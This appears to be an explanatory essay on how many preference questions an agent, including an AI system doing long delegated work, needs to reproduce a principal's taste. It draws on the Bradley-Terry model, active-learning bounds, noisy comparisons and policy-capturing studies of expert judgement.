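# Specifying a Principal's Taste for Long Delegated Work: How Much Preference Information an Agent Needs

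## What it means to delegate by taste

Delegating work also means delegating decisions. Someone who asks another person to edit a book or furnish a house can't foresee every choice involved, so they leave many of them to the person doing the work. Facts or instructions settle some of these choices. Others have no right answer apart from what the person who delegated the job would have wanted, so making them well requires knowing something about that person's taste. Assistants and architects have long had to work out how much they need to know, and the same question now applies to AI systems that work alone for hours or days at a time.

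Economists call the person who hands over the work the principal and the one who does it the agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent for a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority". Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, saw elements of it in essentially all contracts. Economists usually worry that the agent has interests of their own. The principal spends money on incentives and monitoring, but still loses something when the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best. Jensen and Meckling called this the residual loss. Delegation by taste is about the residual loss that even a perfectly loyal agent will cause if they do not know what the principal likes, which better pay does not reduce.

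The agent may be a person or an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which defines delegation for AI agents, calls for "clear specifications regarding roles and boundaries" and "clarity of intent". A principal can write down boundaries fairly easily, but it is much harder to specify intent about a choice nobody has foreseen.

Suppose an editor delegates an anthology of forty essays. The work lasts six months and involves about 2,000 judgement calls, roughly fifty for each essay, such as which of a writer's two best pieces to take, whether to cut a slow opening, and how much a headnote should explain. Twenty of these calls shape the rest. For example, if the agent decides that the book should argue a case instead of showing a range, hundreds of later calls depend on that decision. The editor is willing to answer 30 questions. At one question per call, the answers would settle 1.5%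 of the calls. If the editor spent twenty answers on the calls that shape the book, the other ten would have to guide the remaining 1,980. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the editor's answers are a sparse specification, meaning preference information that is small compared with the number of choices it must guide.

### Taste and foresight

In delegation, taste is the principal's ranking of options where no external test settles which is better. Many decisions in the anthology are not matters of taste. Whether a quotation is accurate can be checked in a library. Sales and course lists will show, in a year or two, which of two essays drew more readers. An agent who can pick that essay beforehand has outcome foresight, the ability to pick the option that later events will show to be better. The editor may well want the other essay anyway. The agent can be right about an outcome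 when the principal is wrong, but the principal has the final say on matters of taste.

Recent papers on AI use the word "taste" for both abilities. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to mean foresight. They collected records of AI agents working on programming and research tasks and looked for decision forks, points in a long task where several directions are open and the choice shapes the later work. They then hid everything after the fork and asked other models which of two directions was better. They took the correct answer from the record, where, for instance, one attempt later passed its tests and the other failed them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word to mean foresight, and trains models to identify which of two papers from the same field and period gathered more citations.

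Labels of this sort are easy to collect in large numbers. Tong and colleagues assembled 720,341 pairs of papers without asking any researcher for a preference. No comparable archive of outcomes exists for an editor's taste, so the evidence has to come from the editor or from people who resemble the editor.

Other work studies taste more directly. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed models a research project and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one from a similar paper. They did not treat the recommended step as objectively correct. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) scored models by how often they agreed with experienced AI safety researchers on which of two research proposals was better. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared proposals written by models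 with what research communities went on to publish, which reflects both what a community likes and what it managed to do. *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026) tests whether models share aesthetic preferences about K-pop with one another, without using a human standard. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) is closest to the editor's case, because its system interviews one person and then predicts that person's ratings of images.

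People conflate the two senses partly because of a philosophical argument that Tong and colleagues cite. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes goes too far, since anyone who ranked John Ogilby equal to Milton would look absurd. He proposed as the standard "the joint verdict" of true judges, people of strong sense and delicate sentiment who have practised, compared widely and freed themselves of prejudice. If such judges agree, their verdict can serve as a test, and taste starts to look like a skill with right answers.

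Hume illustrates the skill with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The discovery vindicates one component of their taste, their perception of the flavors, but it can't confirm that a hint of iron makes a wine worse.

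Hume also left room for differences that no judge can settle. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and such preferences are blameless "because there is no standard, by which they can be decided". Scholars dispute how much agreement this leaves. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* describes one camp that reads the true judges as ideal critics who never disagree, and another that stresses the passages where even the best critics differ. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes the blameless differences. Living experts often disagree before they discuss their judgements. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement among their researchers at 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs and the authors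 had kept only strongly confident judgements, and to 77% in the final benchmark, which excludes close calls.

The agent can learn from other people's anthologies where qualified editors agree, and save its questions for matters on which they differ without being at fault, since only the principal can answer those. Both parts count as taste, because agreement among editors is not an external test. If every other editor would keep an essay and the principal would cut it, the agent should cut it.

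### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry rule

The simplest question an agent can ask is a comparison, which shows two options and asks which the principal prefers. To learn from the answer, the agent needs some account of how preferences produce answers. The usual one starts with a utility function u, a rule that gives each option a number, so that the preferred option has the higher number. The Bradley-Terry rule then turns a gap in utility into a probability:

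P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023). It is now the standard way to train AI models on human preferences.

Suppose essay A has utility 2 for the editor and essay B has utility 1. The gap is 1, so the probability that the editor chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Asked on many different days, the editor would choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises the figure to 95%, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50%. Utilities of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that data can therefore fix the utilities only up to an added constant. The agent uses the formula in reverse to estimate the gap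 from the editor's choices. If the editor picks A over B three times in four, the best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rule's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number captures them, and that each comparison is independent of the others. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The editor of an anthology, for example, might prefer essay A to B for its argument, B to C for its prose, and C to A because C is less well known. And once the book has two essays about the same war, a third loses much of its appeal.

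If every essay has its own separate utility, the agent learns nothing about C and D from an answer about A and B. It can apply one answer to other choices, and so ask fewer questions, only if utility depends on features that essays share, such as length, tone or age. A preference for A over B is then also evidence about what the editor likes in general.

### Scoring the agent

The basic measure of success is the match rate, the share of the principal's choices that the agent predicts correctly, counting only choices it did not learn from. With two options, random guessing gives 50%. An agent usually can't reach 100%, because the principal does not always repeat the same choice. In the example above, an agent that knew both utilities exactly would still mispredict 27% of the editor's answers. The match rate is therefore best compared with the noise ceiling, the highest rate any agent could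 reach given this inconsistency. The match rate also weights all choices equally, so an agent that matched the editor on 99% of the 2,000 calls could have missed all twenty that shape the book.

Many language models change their answer when the same two options appear in the opposite order. Researchers therefore often ask each question twice, once in each order, and report both-order accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct only if both answers are right. The score expected from guessing depends on how the agent guesses. An agent that guesses afresh each time scores 25%. One that picks an option at random and sticks with it when the order changes scores 50%. One that always picks the first option scores zero. A tendency to choose by position probably explains why a small model in Tong and colleagues' tests scored only 5.3% before training, compared with 61.9% after it.

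The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. The best model in Pan and colleagues' tests got 59.7% by both-order accuracy, which is harder to achieve than the 60% that the best model in Baig and colleagues' tests got on a measure where chance is 50%. On the same set of answers, one of the models that Pan and colleagues trained averaged 62.4% over the two orders but got only 47.9% of questions right in both, so its success depended on the order for 29% of them.

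Even so, 25% is a low baseline. Trehan and Chopra use it as their random baseline, and all eight of their models exceed it, agreeing with the authors in both orders on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. But a model that guessed anew each time would change its choice with the order on half the pairs, and these models did so on only 12.5% to 28.7%. The better comparison is therefore with a model that guesses consistently. A model that changed its choice on 20% of the pairs and chose arbitrarily but consistently on the rest would score 40%, so the lowest score of 45%, on a set of 80 pairs, is weak evidence of any shared taste.

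### When thirty answers could guide two thousand choices

Suppose the editor answers all 30 questions in the first week and then leaves the agent to work alone. Those answers could guide the whole book if five conditions held, and the following sections test each one.

Delegating by taste requires a fairly simple rule behind the editor's choices. If a few considerations drive most of them (for example, a clear argument matters more than fine prose, and a fresh voice more than a famous name), one answer from the editor applies to hundreds of decisions, whereas it would apply to only one if every choice had its own reason.

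The agent also needs a good prior, meaning sound beliefs about the editor's taste before the two have communicated. An agent that knows what most anthologists want doesn't need to ask whether the editor minds a dull opening essay. With a better prior, the agent can manage even when the rule it still has to learn is more complicated.

The editor's answers have to be reasonably consistent. When two options differ in utility by 1, the editor chooses the one with lower utility more than a quarter of the time, and with only 30 answers the agent can't ask every question three times.

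The agent should ask the editor to compare two good essays that differ in the one respect it is unsure about. If it asks the editor to compare a superb essay with a feeble one, it learns nothing, because it could have predicted the answer.

Finally, later choices have to resemble the ones the agent asked about. In the first week, the editor will probably answer questions about which essays to include. By the fifth month, the agent is trimming footnotes and writing jacket copy, and the editor's preference for plain argument over fine prose may not apply to the back cover.

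## How many answers would be enough in principle

A question with two possible answers splits the tastes the editor might have into two groups, and the answer rules one out. If the groups are equal, the answer halves the number of possibilities, and no question can do better on average. Two answers can therefore distinguish at most four tastes, three at most eight, and k at most 2^k. An agent that must tell N equally likely tastes apart needs at least log2 N answers. This quantity is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from an answer that halves the possibilities.

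Thirty yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2^30 tastes, or about 1.07 billion. If the 2,000 calls were independent and each had two options, there would be 2^2000 possible tastes, and the agent would need 2,000 answers, one for each call. Thirty answers can be enough only if the editor's choices are so closely related that almost none of those combinations could occur. A good prior reduces the number of answers needed, because it makes some tastes more likely than others from the start.

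### Taste as a weighted sum

The usual way to tie choices together is to suppose that the editor's utility for an essay is a weighted sum of d features:

u(essay) = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd

For example, x1 might be the clarity of the argument and w1 the importance the editor gives it. The arithmetic applies only if a handful of features can describe an expert's choices, which is an empirical question.

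Suppose that only argument and prose count, with weights w1 and w2. Essay A scores three points higher than essay B on argument, and B scores two points higher on prose. The editor prefers A if 3w1 is greater than 2w2, which means that w1/w2 is greater than two-thirds. The agent learns from the editor's answer whether the ratio is above or below two-thirds, and it can choose the next pair of essays to test a ratio in the middle of the remaining range. With d features, the possible weights fill a d-dimensional space. Each comparison divides that space with a flat boundary, and the answer rules out everything on one side.

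The agent doesn't need the exact weights. If it can mispredict a share ε of the editor's comparisons, it is roughly enough to place each weight on a scale with 1/ε steps. That leaves (1/ε)^d tastes to tell apart, which takes d log2(1/ε) answers. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) gives a lower bound of the same order for any method, because describing a rule of this kind to within ε takes about d log(1/ε) bits. The paper also cites algorithms that need only about that many well-chosen questions if the cases follow a reasonably regular distribution, such as a bell curve.

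With six features and an error of 5%, each weight in the anthology example has 20 steps, which gives 20^6, or 64 million, possible tastes. Telling them apart would take about 26 two-way answers (log2 of 64 million), so the editor's 30 would be enough. If the later calls resembled the comparisons, the agent would get about 100 of the 2,000 wrong, including, on average, one of the twenty that shape the book.

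### Why random questions cost more

The figure of 26 depends on asking the right questions. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) starts with the case of a single feature, which shows why. Suppose the editor has a maximum length for headnotes, somewhere between zero and 1,000 words, and can say whether any given length is acceptable. An agent that asks about 500 words, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range this way knows the limit to within about 31 words after five questions. An agent that asks about random lengths learns something only when a length falls between the longest one the editor has accepted and the shortest one the editor has rejected. Once that gap is down to 50 words, the agent could have predicted the answers to 19 of every 20 random questions. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε random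 questions, compared with log2(1/ε) chosen ones.

With d features, the figures become roughly d/ε and d log2(1/ε). The agent in the example would need about 120 random comparisons to match 26 chosen ones. Halving the error to 2.5% would take six more chosen comparisons, one for each feature, or another 120 random ones.

The number of questions also depends on their form. If the agent asks whether each essay belongs in the book, and the editor accepts one in fifty, it should expect to ask about fifty questions before the first yes, however cleverly it chooses the essays. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for verdicts of this sort, an agent choosing from a stock of existing cases does little better than one asking at random, unless the stock is astronomically large. Asking which of two essays the editor prefers avoids the problem, because swapping the essays swaps the answer, so neither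 answer is rare. If the agent has to ask for verdicts, the editor can save it most of the search by providing a few essays from the rarer group.

Some collections of essays would require many questions however well the agent chose them. The 2011 paper constructs sets of cases, with three or more features, on which no choice of questions beats 1/ε. The agent can get around this limit if it is allowed to make up the options it asks about. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent can predict the verdict on all n cases after close to d log n questions, whatever the cases are. An agent can easily draft two headnotes to ask about. It can't commission two essays for that purpose, but it could describe two imaginary ones and ask which the editor would prefer.

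### Ranking a longlist

Suppose the editor has a longlist of 400 essays for the forty places and wants it ranked by preference. Without features, the agent has to treat all 400! orders as possible. Standard sorting methods take about n log2 n comparisons for n items, which is about 3,460 here.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how much features reduce the number of comparisons needed. They treat each item and the person's taste as points in d-dimensional space, and assume that the person prefers whichever item is closer to their taste. Weighted sums are a special case. Under this assumption, the number of possible rankings of n items grows roughly as n^(2d), far more slowly than n!, so the minimum is on the order of 2d log2 n comparisons, or about 104 for six features and 400 essays.

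Their algorithm comes close to the minimum number of questions. It takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked, asking the person only when earlier answers leave the result open. Once it has ranked k items, the chance that any one new comparison is still open is on the order of 1/k². Each new item involves up to k comparisons, so it requires about 1/k questions on average, and summing 1/k over n items gives a total that grows as log n. Including the dependence on d, the average number of questions is a constant times d log n. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum.

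Random comparisons do much worse here too, since the agent would have to ask about almost all of the 79,800 pairs to be sure of the order. The result for chosen comparisons is an average, and Jamieson and Nowak also describe arrangements, possible with as few as two features, that can require at least n − 1 questions. An agent filling an anthology can usually stop well short of a full ranking, because it doesn't need to know which of two rejected essays the editor dislikes more.

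### When some answers are wrong

So far every answer has been correct. Suppose now that each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It then carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The information in an answer falls from one bit when answers are never wrong to zero when they are wrong half the time. At an error rate of p = 20%, H(p) is 0.72, so each answer carries 0.28 bits. The agent in the anthology example still needs 26 bits, which would take about 93 answers (26 / 0.28), three times as many as the editor has offered. Thirty answers of this quality carry 8.3 bits, enough to distinguish about 320 tastes, compared with about a billion if the answers were never wrong.

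| Error the agent can tolerate | Chosen comparisons, no wrong answers | Random comparisons, no wrong answers | Chosen comparisons, 20% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 60 | 72 |
| 5% | 26 | 120 | 93 |
| 1% | 40 | 600 | 143 |

These figures, all for six features, are only orders of magnitude, because the formulas leave out constant multipliers and working methods don't always reach the limit. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, prove that no method can sort a long list with fewer noisy comparisons than the bit count implies, but the best method they found needs about twice as many. Greater certainty also requires more questions. By the lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), searching for one position in a long list with 20% wrong answers takes about seven additional questions for the agent to be 95% sure of the result, and about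 eleven for it to be 99% sure.

An agent can guard against wrong answers by treating each answer as evidence that makes some tastes less likely without eliminating them, so that later questions can correct earlier mistakes. This works better than asking every question three times and going with the majority. If 20% of answers are wrong, the majority is still wrong about 10% of the time, so an agent that asked each of its 26 questions three times would collect 78 answers and still reach two or three false conclusions.

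Repeating a question may not help with a single person because, as Jamieson and Nowak point out, someone who gives a wrong answer may give the same one every time. They suggest asking about a third item instead. If the editor prefers A to C and C to B, that supports A over B without repeating the original question. They tested this approach on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With two features, their algorithm used 14.5% of the possible comparisons and disagreed with the human judgements 31% of the time. With three, it used 18.5% and disagreed 29% of the time. A map of the sounds built from the full data still disagreed 23% of the time with two features and 21% with three, so most of the error came from the features or the judges, and more questions would not have removed it.

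The assumption that every question has the same error rate is also optimistic. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the editor's answers are least reliable when two essays are nearly equal in utility, and a careful agent ends up asking about those pairs. At a utility gap of 0.2, the editor picks the lower-utility essay 45% of the time, and the answer provides less than a hundredth of a bit. High accuracy on close calls therefore takes many more answers than the table suggests, although mistakes on close calls also lose the editor the least utility.

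### Features the agent has to find

All these counts are for an agent that knows which features matter and can score every essay on them. If only six of 100 candidate features matter, there are about 1.2 billion ways to pick the six. Finding the right set takes another 30 bits, which more than doubles the original 26. With 20 candidates, it takes another 15 bits.

A feature missing from the list is a bigger problem. Suppose the editor avoids essays that other anthologies have already reprinted, and the agent has no record of reprints. The editor may then value two essays very differently even though they look identical to the agent. The agent will mistake the editor's consistent choices for noise, and more questions about the features on its list won't fix this. Comparisons also reveal differences in utility only over the range of options that the questions covered, as *A Survey of Reinforcement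 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

### Preferences and mistakes

The counts also depend on a link between what the editor chooses and what the editor wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot establish that link. They divide a person into a reward function, which plays the part of the utility function here, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

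An editor who cuts every slow opening may like brisk openings and choose well, like slow openings and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and cut out of habit. Each explanation fits every cut the agent has seen and every cut it will see, so watching for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann give a less contrived example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand and calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which make a win likely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confident manner, which suggests that he will. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though the two wants are exact opposites.

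Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent can't rule out the perverse explanations by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, and once a program does that, it takes only a few more lines to add "and the person wants nothing" or "and the person wants to do exactly this". These empty explanations are therefore among the shortest available. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also adds very little, so the explanation in which the editor loves slow openings and always errs is about as simple as the one in which the editor dislikes them and chooses well. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

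The weaker part of their argument, which they label a conjecture, is that the explanation a reasonable observer would give is more complicated than the empty ones. They point to how much detail it would need, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But this doesn't prove the conjecture, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The problem of reversed preferences remains even if the conjecture is false.

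Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to predict the editor's choices in familiar situations. All three explanations of the slow openings predict the same cuts, so they would have the same match rate. The differences between them matter when the situation changes. An editor who learned to cut slow openings at a magazine with tight page limits may want to keep them in a long book. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in economics, where different reward functions can fit a person's past behaviour perfectly but predict different behaviour in a new environment.

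Reading more of the editor's past work may not help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible situations would have produced the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies on the records alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are. For example, past anthologies full of short essays can't show whether the editor likes short essays or the publisher was saving paper. The agent could find out by asking the editor what they would do with unlimited pages, provided it assumes that they answer sincerely and with reasonable judgement.

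Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They argue that people must share some of them, since people routinely agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The Bradley-Terry rule contains one, because it says that the editor picks the preferred option more often than not. Later work has looked for assumptions that are weaker or closer to the truth:

- *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which Armstrong and Mindermann called "a promising first try", starts from a person who is rational apart from random error and adjusts that picture to fit systematic mistakes.
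- *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a known bias can even help. In one of its examples, a rational person steers away from a hole whatever they want, which reveals nothing. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, and so reveals which reward that is.
- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what works. In general, an observer can infer only which action they prefer in each situation, and needs an assumption about how they err to learn how they rank the rest.

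Response times are another source of evidence. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the fact that when choices are noisy, choosing one option more often doesn't prove a preference for it. The editor might choose A 60% of the time by a small margin and B 40% of the time by a large one, and like B better on average. But people decide faster when the difference is larger, so those choices of B would be quick. If the editor faces the same pair many times, and the choices of A made within any given response time outnumber the choices of B made within it, the agent can conclude that the editor likes A at least as much as B, without assuming anything about how the noise is distributed. The agent still has to assume that easier choices are faster, and thirty answers are far too few to apply the test pair by pair.

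Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, finds that answers are similarly ambiguous when an agent doesn't know how closely people looked. An editor who chooses each of two essays half the time may value them equally, or may have skimmed both and missed a large difference, such as a flaw in the argument on the last page. An agent cannot separate the editor's preferences from the editor's attention and default habits from the answers alone. Xing also analyzed 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers, and found cycles that no single set of utilities could produce. These cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. Inattention could explain the cycles, but so could pooling the votes of people with different tastes.

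When attention is low, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of the attention, so an editor who reads half as closely has to answer about four times as many questions to provide the same information. Choosing the questions carefully doesn't remove this effect. An agent that can ask 30 questions may therefore learn more by marking the passages where two essays differ than by finding a slightly better pair to compare.

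## How few features reproduce an expert's judgments

The estimate of 26 answers depends on the assumption that six known features describe the editor's taste. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions on doctors, loan officers and other professionals since the 1950s, with a method called policy capturing. A researcher shows an expert many cases, each described by the same few features, which psychologists call cues, and records the expert's judgement of each case. A regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues closest to those judgements. For example, the editor might rate 100 essays that someone has already scored for argument, prose and originality, and the fitted weights would predict the editor's rating of the next one. The weights come from experts' judgements rather than their own accounts of what matters to them, which may be wrong.

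Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who wanted to know "what is on the corn judge's mind". *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (2026) points out that the method models the results of judgment without specifying the process. That is enough for an agent that only has to make the same choices as the editor.

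### The lens model equation

In most of these studies the experts predict something that researchers can check, such as a diagnosis. The lens model, named for the idea that a judge sees the outcome only through the cues, fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the judge's ratings and the other predicts the outcome. The lens model equation connects them:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

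Every term is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- R_e, predictability, measures how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
- R_s, consistency, measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judge's own ratings.
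- G, matching, is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the outcome requires.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums miss. It is above zero when the judge knows something valid that a weighted sum leaves out, such as an exception or an unlisted cue.

Judgments of taste have no outcome to check them against, so the relevant term is R_s, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of a weighted sum of the cues. If ratings follow a bell curve, a model whose predictions correlate with them at r puts a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of all pairs in the same order as the judge, so an R_s of 0.80 corresponds to a match rate of about 80%. The name "consistency" is a little misleading, because R_s also drops when a perfectly consistent judge follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum of the listed cues.

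### Why a model can beat the judge it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The clinicians saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. A weighted sum of those scores reached an average R_s of 0.77, which corresponds to ordering about 78% of pairs of patients as the clinician did, even though clinical lore held that patterns among the scales mattered more than the individual scales.

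The models also predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinicians did. The average correlation was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinician they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted each model to about 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the model was still more accurate than the clinician 72% of the time.

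According to the equation, the gain came from the model's consistency. A model applies its weights the same way every time, whereas a clinician gets tired, bored or distracted. Setting R_s to 1 raises achievement by G × R_e × (1 − R_s), which with Goldberg's averages is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072. The model loses the term containing C, which had contributed 0.046, so the net gain is about 0.03, as observed. The averaged ratings of all 29 clinicians further support this explanation. Averaging had already removed most of the individual lapses, and a model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 compared with 0.35).

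An agent that copies the editor's rule without the editor's lapses should likewise choose what the editor would choose on most days. But C was above zero, so some of what the models treated as error was sound judgement. Goldberg could check this against the diagnoses. Nobody has an equivalent record for an editor, so when an agent sees the editor depart from the fitted rule, it can't easily tell a lapse from a good exception.

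### Crude weights do nearly as well

Dawes asked how much the experts' weights had contributed. He and Bernard Corrigan had compared models of judges with models that used random weights and kept only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried putting the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

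| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

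Equal weights beat the model of the judge in all five. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues and knowing which direction each one points, but poor at combining them. These figures measure how well outcomes were predicted, so they don't show that equal weights would reproduce any one clinician's judgments. The mathematical reason for them still applies to taste, though. Weighted sums tend to agree when their weights have the same signs, even if the sizes of the weights differ a good deal. If the editor gives prose twice the weight of argument and the agent weights them equally, their scores correlate at 0.95 as long as the two features are unrelated, and they put about 90% of pairs in the same order. With six unrelated features and true weights drawn at random as Dawes and Corrigan drew theirs, equal weights put roughly four pairs in five in the right order.

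Estimating the weights properly takes far more data. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. For six features, that means 90 to 120 rated essays. An editor who rates only 30 would do better to tell the agent whether each feature makes an essay better or worse, unless the agent can choose its questions well enough to make up for the missing ratings.

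This agreement fails if the agent has a feature's direction wrong, and people's tastes may differ in exactly this way. For example, one editor likes long essays and another likes short ones.

### How well weighted sums fit in general

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 judgements from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. (The 2008 published version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) R_s averaged 0.80. Judges' achievement averaged 0.55, while models of the judges would have reached 0.64. R_s did not depend on the number of cues and was about as high for experts (0.83) as for novices (0.79).

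The average somewhat overstates how well a weighted sum reproduces the judgments, because a regression also fits chance patterns in the data. If someone rated 25 cases at random, a regression on ten cues would still give an R_s of about 0.65, and in a quarter of the tasks judges rated 25 cases or fewer. The overstatement is small when there are few cues, as in most of the laboratory tasks, or many cases, as in Goldberg's study.

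A more serious difficulty is that most of the judges received the cues as ready-made numbers. A clinician who sees 11 scores can't use a twelfth, so the design limits how complicated the judgement can be, whereas an editor reads whole essays. Karelaia and Hogarth's closest comparison is between tasks that supplied the cues and tasks in which judges had to find them. Among tasks with more than three cues, R_s was 0.83 when researchers supplied the cues and 0.75 when judges had to find them, or about 81% and 77% of pairs. This drop is real but not large, and it rests on 27 tasks. Across all tasks, regardless of the number of cues, C was also higher when judges found their own (0.13 compared with 0.03), which suggests that they were using information the researchers had left out.

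Models have less of an advantage over experts than over beginners. Across 52 tasks, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found an average gain in correlation of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. Only four of the tasks used another person's opinion as the standard, such as faculty ratings of students. The average gain for those four was also 0.03, but the margin of error ran from −0.19 to 0.25, so it is not good evidence either way about judgements that resemble taste.

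### Liking for paintings

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, tested whether the kind of model used for medical diagnosis could also predict which paintings people like. They published the finished study in 2021. Software measured low-level features of each painting, such as its average hue, brightness and contrast. People with experience of art scored each painting on four high-level features: abstract or concrete, dynamic or still, hot or cold, and positive or negative in mood. A regression then selected a small set of features that worked across participants and weighted them separately for each person. The model predicted ratings of paintings that were not used to fit it.

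The group repeated the result in a brain-imaging study, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023). Six people each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3, and the model predicted every participant's ratings better than chance. A neural network trained first to recognise objects and then on ratings of art did about as well, without anyone specifying the features for it. Caltech, where the group works, reported that the original model, trained only on art, could also predict which photographs people would like.

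Doing better than chance is a much weaker result than an R_s of 0.8. None of the six participants saw a painting twice, so their data can't show how much of the remaining variation came from inconsistency and how much from features the model lacked. John O'Doherty, the senior author, thinks features are missing. He said in *New study offers insight into how people make aesthetic judgments* (2021), a Caltech press release that Medical Xpress republished, that the model doesn't explain an individual part of taste, which may depend on a painting's meaning and the viewer's past.

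Later work supports him. *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (2023) gave participants a questionnaire about their memories, interests and identity, then used a neural network to redraw photographs related to each person's answers in the style of existing artworks. People found the pictures made for them more appealing than matched pictures made for someone else. A list of hues and contrasts can't capture this preference, because it depends on how the picture relates to the viewer.

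The weights also change with the kind of object. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* (2020) tested colour and sharpness on images of faces, snacks and fractal patterns. More saturated colours made only the faces more attractive to participants, and some effects differed depending on whether people rated the images or chose between them. *Aesthetic Perception of Line Patterns* (2020) found that the features that predict how pleasing people find line patterns differ from those that predict it for textures. An anthology may well need different weights for its essays and its headnotes.

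### Where the weighted sum fails

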